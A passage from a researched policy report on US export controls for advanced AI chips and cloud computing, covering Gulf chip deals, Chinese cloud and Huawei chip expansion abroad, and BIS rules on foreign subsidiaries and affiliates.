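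The exemption for government agencies covers the armed forces but not state-owned corporations. An Emirati army unit can therefore import chips without a licence, while a state-owned oil company cannot. This is nearly the reverse of how the United States treats China. The UAE is a US military partner, so Washington has other ways of dealing with its defence ministry. Washington may be less sure what a company would do with the chips, or whom it would let use them.

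The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. BIS has not explained what becoming an American company means. Registering in a US state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake to an American firm. According to EnterpriseAM, Bloomberg had reported exploratory talks about such a sale, and export control specialists had never seen a clause like this one. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring.

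The clause makes some sense as a way to control rentals. BIS can regulate a foreign company mainly through the American goods it uses, whereas US law covers far more of what an American company does. If G42 became American, Washington would have more legal authority over how it runs its cloud business as well as over its chip orders.

As of late October 2026, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, the campus's opening cluster, were due to start operating before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. That could power roughly 85,000 B300s at Humain's rate of power use. The title suggests that G42 hopes to sell AI services abroad, so many of the eventual users may be outside both the UAE and the original agreement. The remote access rule of November 2026 also requires a licence for chips going to the UAE, except in deals that involve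 only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight.

The war with Iran has added a risk that export law cannot deal with. A customer renting computing power from abroad can now lose it in an attack, even if no government has decided to withdraw it. Strikes in March 2026 hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its zones there.

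### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Humain, which Saudi Arabia launched in May 2025, is easier to classify than most of the Chinese firms. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns 51 per cent of it, and the state oil company, Aramco, has bought the other 49 per cent for $2.6 billion, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). The company develops data centres, cloud services and AI models. Its chip orders reflect Saudi state policy fairly directly, although it still needs paying customers.

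EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Humain's latest agreement with Nvidia covers up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. It begins with the 6,000 B300s at the end of 2026, and about 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips follow from mid-2027. Both this article and The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) report that 50 megawatts of the total are for an American customer that Humain has not named.

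The 27,000 chips would fit within the 35,000 that Washington approved, but Humain's plans exceed that limit. It is aiming for 1.7 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, enough for about 500,000 chips at the power use of its Vera Rubin order. Either the United States will have to approve many more chips or much of the space will stay empty. The second outcome is plausible because targets of this kind often slip.

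Humain is also arranging to supply other cloud companies. Nebius, an AI cloud provider, has signed a preliminary framework for up to 50 megawatts, starting at the end of 2027, at a planned site on the Red Sea coast that another company, DataVolt, will own and operate. If the plan goes ahead, a user could rent computing power from Nebius in DataVolt's building, as part of a project that the Saudi state finances. The two governments' agreement would cover the start of that chain, but the user would have dealt only with Nebius.

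The newest Gulf agreement addresses this more directly. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Only 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The conditions cover physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks, and BIS is to monitor them. Wilkins notes in *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* that this is far larger than the approvals for Saudi Arabia and the UAE in 2025.

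In the Gulf deals, governments help set the terms and BIS has a continuing job of checking them. But Congress doesn't get the kind of formal notice it receives before a large arms sale, because AI chips are not on the list of defence articles. The security conditions are also mostly private, so an outside analyst can see how many chips Washington allowed but not what would count as a breach.

### Promoting exports

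The US government is also trying to sell AI systems abroad. In an ordinary arms sale, the buyer makes the request, but under the American AI Exports Program, US officials take a list of ready-made packages to foreign governments and companies. President Trump created the programme through Executive Order 14320, and the administration has since renamed it the American SI Exports Program, after "super intelligence".

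The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invited groups of companies to offer complete packages of hardware, data, models, security and applications. The agency said in July that it had received 78 applications by the end of June 2026. On 16 November the government chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM. Selection brings government support but no export contract, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.

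The programme's effect on licensing is uncertain. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, writes that chosen packages get faster export control reviews. The International Trade Administration offers only "priority consideration for transaction-specific export control engagement", along with diplomatic support and easier access to federal finance, so a compliance officer should not treat a place on the list as a licence.

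Before the selection, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government risked approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. The list gives this argument some support, since foreign customers already know Microsoft and IBM. So does the programme's second phase, which opened on 30 November and lets companies apply for help with a specific deal, because many of those deals will already be under way. Government help could still make a difference where a buyer is short of money or is choosing between American and Chinese suppliers, but no sales have been completed yet that would show whether it does.

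### Power over networks

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) offers a way to think about what the United States gains from these sales. The two political scientists argued that global networks tend to concentrate traffic in a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can exploit it if it also has the laws and agencies to do so. The state can watch what passes through the hub, which they called the panopticon effect, or shut a rival out, which they called the chokepoint effect.

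Their best-known case is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. The US Treasury used SWIFT records to trace terrorist finance after the September 11 attacks. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions and American pressure.

Nvidia is a hub in this sense, but it works as a chokepoint only when it sells chips. Washington can deny a customer the next generation of chips, but it sees very little after a sale. A cloud provider is a better fit because it can observe the customer's account throughout the contract and cut off access at any time.

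The theory does not fit cloud computing perfectly. Banks had no real substitute for SWIFT, whereas a customer that Amazon turns away can try a smaller provider in Malaysia or a Chinese cloud company's overseas data centre. A cloud provider also sees less than a payment network does, since the size of a computing job gives little indication of its purpose. And for years the United States had the hubs but no clear rule for using them, because BIS did not treat cloud services as exports. The theory still helps explain why the November 2026 rule mattered even though nobody had built anything new.

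Farrell and Newman also expected states to look for ways around hubs that others use against them. Tencent's plan to move some of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese chips is an early sign of this.

### Cost and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz gave two main reasons why some military innovations spread quickly and others hardly at all. One is the financial cost, which is lower when a technology also has commercial uses. The other is how much an armed force must reorganise itself to use the innovation. Aircraft carriers are expensive and demand years of practice, so very few navies operate them well.

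Renting greatly reduces the financial barrier. Suppose a laboratory needs a cluster for 90 days and the machines would last five years. A buyer pays for all 1,825 days, while a renter pays for about 5 per cent of them, plus the provider's profit and a charge for idle time. The renter also avoids building a data centre and hiring people to run it.

Renting lowers the organisational barrier much less. The user still needs engineers who can train a model across thousands of chips, and an army would have to change how it plans and fights to benefit much from the model. Horowitz's theory would therefore suggest that renting helps most where people have the skills but lack the hardware, which fairly describes China's leading AI laboratories. A government with money but no engineers would be expected to gain much less.

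The theory is hard to apply here because it is about military methods, while compute is an input with many uses. An army would also be reluctant to put secret data on a foreign company's servers, but it might be more willing to train a general-purpose model there, take it home and adapt it in private.

### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

The more foreign data centres American cloud companies run, the stronger a chokepoint they provide. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how many they run in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. They used an AI search tool to look for projects in 193 countries, ran ordinary searches where it found nothing clear, and checked the entries by hand. Their data, collected until the third quarter of 2024, cover 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion.

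The researchers looked for each project's operator, meaning the company that ran the site or provided cloud services from it. They used investment as a rough substitute for computing power because few projects disclosed their chips.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
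| No known operator | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but 48 per cent of them by value. That figure counts every project without a known operator as not American. If all of those had American operators, the share would be 84 per cent, so the true figure for this sample could be anywhere between the two.

Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's compute the US government could claim some authority over. They took an estimate that 54 per cent of capacity is in the United States and added 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, which gives 76 per cent. This calculation is probably too simple, because the 54 per cent comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that companies such as Amazon and Google use, and may not hold for smaller ones. The researchers also warn that public information about Chinese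 investment is poor, which could make the American share look too high.

The search terms referred to "sovereign compute projects", so the sample may lean towards projects with government involvement. It also predates the Gulf deals and the recent growth in Southeast Asia. It is better evidence that American operators were important in 2024 than of their exact share now.

Companies counted as operators also differ in how much control they have. The researchers' list of American operators includes Equinix, which mostly offers colocation. Equinix could cut off a tenant's power, but it would know much less than Amazon does about who is using the chips.

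Where an American company does run the service, Washington can regulate chips already abroad, which older export controls did not allow. Richardson and colleagues base this claim on the nationality principle in international law, which lets a state make rules for its own companies wherever they operate. The host country can also make rules for a data centre on its territory, so an American order to cut off a customer in Abu Dhabi or Doha could well lead to a diplomatic dispute.

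Washington appears to be using this kind of leverage in Qatar, where two-thirds of the chips are for American operators. For QAI's 100,000 chips, it would have to rely on the licence conditions, BIS inspections and Qatar's wish to keep buying.

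## Tracing Chinese cloud services and AI chips sold abroad

Washington has the most power over a foreign data centre when an American company runs it on American chips. Chinese companies run some data centres in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia, and a few are starting to fill them with Chinese chips. Officials tracing these deals have to follow goods and services leaving China, while US controls mainly cover what enters it.

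### How a Chinese cloud company expands

Cloud companies divide their networks into regions. A region is an area, usually around one city, where the company runs its data centres as a single service. Each region has one or more availability zones, which are sites with separate power and cooling, so a fault at one does not stop the others.

A company entering a new country usually starts by registering a local subsidiary, which can sign leases, import servers and hire staff. The subsidiary is easy to trace because it normally carries the parent's name. The customer's contract may be with another company in the same group, often one in Singapore, so both companies are worth checking.

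The provider then needs a data centre, and it often leases one from another company. In September 2026 BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud business, announced its first Middle Eastern region, which will use the existing data centres of the Saudi telephone operator Mobily, according to *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Leasing is quicker than building, and it leaves fewer public records because the provider buys no land and needs no planning permission. An official might find only Mobily's name on the property records and ByteDance's only in the service contract.

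Companies announce large budgets for this expansion, but the budgets are hard to divide by country. In 2025, Alibaba committed about $52 billion over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure, and it wants more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, according to ITPro's *Alibaba Cloud eyes European gains in global infrastructure build-out* (2026). Both figures include China, where Alibaba does most of its business, so neither measures how fast it is growing abroad.

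The published region counts also combine regions inside and outside mainland China. Alibaba had 109 availability zones in 32 regions in late October 2026, according to ITPro's *Alibaba Cloud's European push continues with first public cloud region*. Huawei Cloud (2026) counted 101 zones in 34 regions in March. Huawei's Asia-Pacific network had five regions, in Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, the Philippines and Hong Kong.

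Providers also announce regions before opening them. In September Alibaba said it would open its first regions in Türkiye, Finland and the Netherlands within twelve months. A month later ITPro described all three as open. But Alibaba's total had risen by only one region and two zones since September. The Amsterdam region and its two new data centres would account for that increase, so the regions in Türkiye and Finland were probably still only planned.

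Tencent Cloud is at an earlier stage in some of the same markets. Tanner's *Tencent Cloud gearing up to launch first cloud region in Malaysia* describes a region still in preparation. In Saudi Arabia, Tencent signed a memorandum with Nourah, a local technology firm, on 1 September 2026 to explore working together, but such a memorandum doesn't commit either side to build facilities or supply chips.

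### Customers first, then AI

Chinese cloud providers' first customers in a new region have often been Chinese companies working abroad. Chen Jing, a researcher quoted in Global Times, thinks the providers are now competing for local firms too. Huawei has done this in Indonesia through Telkomsel, the country's leading mobile operator, and more than 300 other partners. In Amsterdam, Alibaba's customers include the software company JetBrains, which is considering Alibaba's Qwen models for its coding assistant.

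Huawei's advertised customers include iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech-recognition company that began expanding abroad in 2023, starting with Singapore. Huawei Cloud (2026) reports that within two weeks it set up computing resources for iFLYTEK to train a large language model, and that the training then ran for 60 days without a break. The United States has had iFLYTEK on the Entity List since 2019, so an American supplier would be very wary of dealing with it.

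AI services usually come after ordinary cloud services. When Alibaba Cloud (2026) opened its Amsterdam region on 29 October, it offered computing, storage, networking and databases, and said services for running AI agents would follow. In South Korea, it added six such services when it opened its third data centre there in August, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud adds a third data center in South Korea* (2026).

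A new Chinese cloud region is weak evidence of new AI computing power, because most of its servers may have no AI chips and an agent service can run on a model hosted in another country. An official judging the deal needs to know how many AI chips the site has and which ones. If they are advanced Nvidia chips, Alibaba needed a US licence for them even in Amsterdam, because its headquarters are in China.

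### State finance and the Digital Silk Road

China's government introduced the Digital Silk Road in 2015 as the digital part of its Belt and Road Initiative, under which Chinese banks finance infrastructure abroad and Chinese companies build much of it. The Digital Silk Road includes undersea cables, mobile networks, data centres and city surveillance systems. The government does not publish a full list of projects, and companies can attach the name to almost anything digital. Analysts can therefore infer very little about who paid for a project from seeing the name in a press release.

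State finance is most likely when the customer is a government. Senegal, for example, opened a national data centre in 2021 with Huawei equipment and a Chinese loan. A profitable company that leases part of a building in Amsterdam has much less need for a policy bank loan.

Two public databases help in the search for this money. AidData, a university research lab at William & Mary in Virginia, compiles Chinese government loans and grants from official documents, news reports and other public sources. It calls its method Tracking Underreported Financial Flows because China does not publish most of these loans. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, keeps the China Global Investment Tracker, which lists Chinese investments and construction contracts abroad worth roughly $100 million or more.

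AidData and the investment tracker both have large gaps for this purpose. AidData's 2021 edition covers commitments made up to 2017, and its next edition covers those up to 2021, so neither could include the cloud regions that opened in 2026. AidData also tracks state finance, so a project that Alibaba paid for itself would not appear. The investment tracker leaves out small deals, which may include leased cloud regions. A project may therefore be missing because it had no state finance, or because it was too recent, too small or too secret.

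### A study of facial-recognition exports

The best statistical evidence on whether Chinese aid and AI exports go together concerns surveillance technology. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) uses data on international sales of facial-recognition and related systems from 2008 to 2021. The researchers started with 1,300 citations from a report by the Carnegie Endowment think tank and confirmed that 313 described real trade deals. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies in that report and surveillance companies in a financial database. Software picked out likely deals, and research assistants checked them.

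The data include 1,636 deals. China was the largest exporter with 250, and the United States was second with 215. The main analysis covers only the world's 100 largest economies, of which China sold to 83 and the United States to 57.

Raw counts could simply reflect China's size as an exporter, so the economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods such as robots and genomic equipment. Their model was:

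trade = β0 + β1 × China + β2 × AI + β3 × (China × AI) + controls + error

For each pair of countries and each type of product, trade is 1 if the first country sold that product to the second and 0 otherwise. The controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. The key number, β3, measures China's extra advantage in surveillance AI, after allowing for how well it sells other advanced goods and how well other countries sell surveillance AI. It is 0.474, or about 47 percentage points, with a small margin of error.

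Beraja and colleagues also found that autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy Chinese surveillance AI, relative to the same gap for other Chinese goods. American sales had no such pattern. The Chinese estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 42 points.

When unrest in one of these countries rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, the country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI that year. Purchases did not rise before the unrest, and the economists found no similar response in mature democracies. They interpret this as a sign that governments buy the technology to control protest.

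On average, elections became less fair in countries that bought more of the technology during unrest. The economists do not claim that the technology caused this, because a government that wants more control may both buy cameras and weaken elections.

The economists also tested the aid explanation, using AidData's figures. Countries that received more Chinese aid were not noticeably more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. The estimated effect was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 10 points in either direction. This is some evidence against the idea that aid drives these sales, but it does not settle the matter, because the margin of error is wide and they had no data on hidden subsidies to the exporters.

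The data come largely from company announcements, so secret deals are missing. The economists knew the value of only about 5 per cent of the deals, so a few cameras and a whole city's surveillance system can each count as one deal. The data are also hard to compare with customs records, which include even small shipments of robots, whereas a surveillance contract usually enters the data only if someone publicised it.

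The result is useful to someone judging a cloud deal mainly as a warning about the buyer. When a police force buys facial recognition after a wave of protests, its purpose is fairly clear. Buying general computing power does not indicate the buyer's purpose as clearly, since a bank and a police force could rent the same servers.

### Huawei's chips abroad

Huawei sells hundreds of thousands of Ascend AI chips in China, but its sales abroad are small and mostly recent. The largest reported project abroad is in Malaysia, where the government was considering Ascend 910C chips in September 2026 for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) national AI system, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. The number of chips was unclear. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* reports that the state-linked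 telephone company Telekom Malaysia manages the project. If the plan goes ahead, Malaysia's government would be the first outside China known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

In South Korea, Huawei began selling the newer Ascend 950 chips and complete computing systems in November, through local partners such as the security company SK Shieldus. This comes from *Huawei начала продавать ИИ-ускорители в Южной Корее* (2026), a Russian report based on the Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes. Huawei was also bidding to build an AI data centre for Egypt's government. In June, it was only considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026).

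None of these reports gives the number of chips involved, which is probably small. In September Eric Xu, a Huawei rotating chairman, said that the company could not make enough chips for China and had no plan for a full-scale expansion abroad. Huawei would supply limited quantities to a few countries where demand was especially strong, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

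Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, Hindustan Times reports. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek planned to use at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, and Huawei had raised that chip's price by 60 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*.

Huawei's chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,000 × 8, or 8,000. That is about half of an H200's and a seventh of a B300's. If all 750,000 chips are Ascend 950s, a year's output has the same total TPP as about 107,000 B300s. In November 2025 the US government allowed just two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, to buy the equivalent of 70,000 B300s.

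Some published comparisons make Huawei look further behind than it is. Tom's Hardware lists Nvidia's H200 at 4,000 trillion operations a second and Huawei's next training chip, the 960DT, at 2,000. But the H200 figure is for data that is half zeros. On ordinary data the H200 also reaches about 2,000, so the 960DT, planned for 2027, would match the speed of Nvidia's 2023 chip.

Epoch AI, a research group, does not expect Huawei to close the gap this decade, even if Huawei keeps to its schedule and Chinese memory makers meet their targets. American limits on chipmaking equipment reduce both the number and the quality of Chinese chips. The shortage could ease if Chinese factories improve faster than Epoch AI expects. Exports might then grow quickly, since Huawei would already have distributors and customers in several countries.

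### The American warning of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and issued guidance on Chinese AI chips. Its press release first said that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. After China protested, BIS changed this to a warning about the risks of using them.

BIS believes that the factories making these chips probably relied on American equipment or software. If so, the foreign direct product rule brings the chips under American export law, even though they were made in China. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, so making them for Huawei would have required a US licence, which BIS presumes nobody had. Another rule, General Prohibition 10, bars anyone from buying, selling, financing or using an item if they know that someone broke the export rules in supplying it.

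Before the guidance, a buyer could claim not to know how Huawei's chips were made. The guidance makes that defence much weaker, perhaps partly by design. It named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but the same reasoning applies to other Chinese chips above the US control thresholds. These include the Ascend 950, whose TPP of 8,000 is well over the limit of 4,800.

The argument is weaker for future chips, because its first step fails if Chinese factories replace their American tools. BIS could then object to the chips only on other grounds. Enforcement abroad is also a political choice. BIS could penalise Telekom Malaysia or cut it off from American technology, but that would damage relations with a country that buys large numbers of Nvidia chips. According to The Business Times, people in the Malaysian government describe the Huawei decision as purely commercial.

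The warning matters to compliance officers even if BIS never punishes a foreign buyer, because a bank that finances an Ascend cluster, or an American firm that maintains one, could be breaking the same rule. Either has much more to lose in the United States than a foreign ministry does.

### Renting Huawei's chips

Huawei can also earn money abroad by renting out its chips. It began offering AI computing in Hong Kong, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore in 2025. On 30 November 2026 it opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to overseas customers, two months after the service went on sale in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service can keep a training job going for 40 days and recover from a fault within ten minutes. IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026) attributes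 the demand to geopolitics and to customers' wish for more than one supplier.

Renting suits a company that is short of chips, because the same machines can serve many customers and Huawei keeps control of them.

Chinese companies can sell computing power abroad while keeping the chips in China. In November a 1 billion yuan ($150 million) cluster of Ascend 950DT chips opened in Shantou, on China's southern coast, to serve customers abroad. Huawei and several other Chinese companies set it up, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. Foreign users send their data to Shantou and receive the results, so no goods pass through customs. Chinese commentators call this "token export", after the small pieces of text that AI models process and providers charge for.

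### Chinese models as a service

Foreign customers can also use a Chinese AI model without knowing or caring whose chips it runs on. They can do so in two ways, which give the Chinese company very different amounts of control.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. A local company can run the model on its own servers, adapt it and sell the service to others. The developer cannot switch the model off or see what users ask. But it decides what goes into the next version, so users who need updates still depend on it to some extent.

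When customers pay to use a model over the internet, it stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can cut them off and may be able to see their questions. A Chinese provider is also legally required to help with intelligence work.

Open weights also let companies sell one another's models. In April 2026 Huawei Cloud began selling access in Asia to six models from the GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Its rival Alibaba developed Qwen. Alibaba's Smart Studio lets customers resell access to models under their own brands. The company named on an invoice may therefore be neither the model's developer nor the chips' owner, and an official may need to ask the reseller who they are.

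Global Times reports that Chinese models processed nearly 61.2 trillion tokens in one week of September 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many models. This is good evidence of demand for the models but not of Chinese computing power abroad, because American and other companies can host open-weight Chinese models on their own Nvidia chips.

The chip shortage limits paid access much more than it limits open weights. DeepSeek has restricted its chatbot since mid-November to free up computing power for training, according to Hindustan Times, and in July the Chinese AI company Moonshot suspended new subscriptions. Each extra foreign customer would make such shortages worse, whereas a foreign company that downloads the weights has to find its own chips.

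### What American export rules can reach

US chip controls apply to American goods and to foreign goods that depend on American technology. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) explains that BIS can restrict a foreign data centre's cloud services by attaching conditions to the licences for its American chips. BIS cannot use this method on a data centre that has no American chips, and a foreign company that downloads a Chinese model can run it without a Chinese data centre.

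| What the foreign customer gets | Where the chips are | What US export rules can reach (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service from a Chinese company using Nvidia chips | Outside China | The Nvidia chips, because the company's parent is in China |
| Ascend chips | The customer's country | Possibly the chips, under the May 2025 guidance |
| Time on Ascend chips | Outside China, or in China | Possibly the chips; it is less clear that renting them counts as use |
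| An open-weight Chinese model | Wherever the customer runs it | Any American chips the customer uses, but not the model |
| Paid access to a model in China | China | Almost nothing, unless the chips are American |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have done little to change this even if BIS had enforced it, because its controls on model weights exempted published weights. The rules also do not apply to a model after its training. Alibaba rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train its models, according to Tan, before the remote access rule of November 2026 restricted such rentals. Losing those chips might delay its next model, but anyone can still use the weights it has already published.

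The customer's government often has more power here than Washington. It can keep a supplier out of public contracts or require companies to store data locally. Dutch and EU law apply to Alibaba's Amsterdam region whatever chips it uses. But these governments may want the service, and some also worry about depending on American companies. Tan also notes the argument that strict American rules could push such customers towards Chinese suppliers.

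That leaves competition as Washington's main response. After Huawei offered to build Egypt's AI data centre, the Trump administration began preparing a rival bid.

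## Tracing purchases made through subsidiaries and intermediaries

Chinese companies also go abroad to buy the American chips they cannot freely buy at home. The most open way is to have a foreign subsidiary place the order. Suppose Alibaba wants servers for a data centre in Malaysia. Its Singapore subsidiary can sign the contract, a Taiwanese company can assemble the servers, and a freight company can deliver them without the servers entering China. Even if every document is accurate, an official who reads only the shipping papers will see a Singapore buyer and a Malaysian address, and will have to look up the buyer's owners to find Alibaba.

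### The headquarters test

The ultimate-parent test in the November 2023 chip rule covers such purchases, because it depends on where the buyer's parent has its headquarters.

A parent company's headquarters may be far from where it is registered. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) traces the ownership of Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that describes its business as procurement, to Alibaba's holding company in the Cayman Islands. Because Alibaba has its headquarters in Hangzhou, Apex needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it wants them delivered. Someone who checked only places of registration would miss this, since neither Singapore nor the Cayman Islands is in Country Group D:5.

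BIS originally put this test among its end-user controls and applied it to both categories of advanced chip. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part about the top category to another section of the regulations, as part of a worldwide licence requirement, and left the part about weaker chips where it was. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it did not explain how this affected the part that had moved.

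Exporters understood that they still needed licences for China and the other countries covered by the controls since 2023, but these did not include Malaysia or Singapore. On one reading of the announcement, Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary still needed a licence to buy a less powerful chip but could buy Nvidia's best chips without one. It is very unlikely that BIS intended this.

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

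BIS rejected that reading a year later. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) argued that the headquarters test was older than the Diffusion Rule, and that the agency's promise not to enforce the rule covered only what the rule had added. Sellers had therefore needed licences for Chinese-owned buyers all along. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed on 17 June that the requirement covered servers and other products containing the top category of chips.

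The guidance came out on a Sunday. Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters, who saw an anonymous paper dated two days earlier, reported that it had been circulating in Washington. The paper warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened", arguing that in most countries Chinese companies could now lawfully buy the strongest chips.

BIS treated chips already in place more leniently than new sales. It told genuine data centre operators that they could keep using and servicing their existing equipment "until further notice". A subsidiary that had bought B300s without a licence could apparently keep running them if it was otherwise following the rules. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tougher controls, objected to this in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026). It wanted the Commerce Department to start taking away access to unlawfully bought chips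 and Congress to investigate how many there were.

### Whether there was ever a gap

A BIS official told Bloomberg that no gap had existed and that anyone who shipped chips to Chinese companies without a licence had broken the law. Hawkins also found, in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, that other administration officials thought such sales had been legal until the guidance appeared. Some export control practitioners agreed.

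BIS gets some support from the fact that some exporters had kept applying for licences, including to ship advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. They probably wouldn't have done so if they were sure they didn't need to. Nvidia itself needed licences regardless, because the Commerce Department had imposed a separate requirement on it by letter. The doubt was about whether licences were also required of companies that buy Nvidia's chips, build servers around them and sell the servers, which is how most customers get the hardware.

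The anonymous paper claimed that in spring 2026 BIS gave one company a written opinion that the company needed no licence. The BIS official called this false. Asked whether the agency had confirmed the gap in any other written communication, the official did not rule it out and said the agency was reviewing its records.

BIS probably has the better legal argument. Its May 2025 announcement did not amend the regulations, which still required a licence for top-category chips almost everywhere. A server maker that sold to Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary without a licence was relying on a vague promise not to enforce those rules. But a company could reasonably complain if BIS punished it for misreading an announcement that BIS took a year to explain. The law firm Hogan Lovells warned that BIS could now pursue such sales on a strict liability basis, meaning the seller can be liable even if it did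 not know about the Chinese parent.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought in that year. A chip industry source told Freifeld and Potkin that the number was in the hundreds of thousands. Hawkins reported that it was unclear whether any such sales had happened, and Nvidia insisted that its partners had behaved as though no loophole existed. FDD pointed to the surge in orders from Southeast Asia, but that is weak evidence because independent rental providers were also buying heavily there.

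China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of abusing export controls, but trade lawyers described the guidance as a clarification of existing rules, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026). The argument ended for new sales on 19 November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, but it still matters for sales made between May 2025 and May 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advises companies worried about past sales to consider disclosing them voluntarily, and to trace who ultimately owns each customer before making new sales.

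### Subsidiaries of listed companies

The headquarters test applies only to advanced chips. Restrictions on ordinary servers and network switches usually depend on whether the buyer is on the Entity List, and a listing traditionally did not cover a company's legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore have an unlisted subsidiary buy the same goods.

BIS tried to end this practice in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, also known as the 50% Rule. It extended the restrictions on a listed party to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. The rule covered owners on the Entity List, a separate list of military end users, and parts of the US sanctions list.

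The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule adds together stakes held by different listed parties, so 30 per cent and 20 per cent make 50, and that it also applies down a chain of ownership. Suppose a listed company owns 60 per cent of a Singapore firm, which owns half of a Malaysian firm. The rule would cover the Singapore firm and count its entire half, so the Malaysian firm would also face the restrictions, even though the listed company's indirect stake is only 30 per cent.

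The rule counts only ownership, so it would not cover a buyer in which a listed company held 49 per cent of the shares and most of the board seats. A careful exporter would still want to know why the stake was just under half. China's golden shares would also be far too small to count. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a buyer but cannot find out how much must investigate further or apply for a licence.

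The Affiliates Rule would matter more for iFLYTEK than for Alibaba. iFLYTEK is on the Entity List, so any unlisted foreign subsidiary in which it held half the shares would need a licence for everything under the EAR, not just chips. Alibaba is on the Pentagon's 1260H list, which does not trigger the rule.

The rule was in force for only about six weeks. Soon after BIS issued it, Beijing introduced new export controls on rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. China refines 91 per cent of the world's supply, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). On 30 October 2025 the two governments reached a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, under which each suspended its new measure. The American suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

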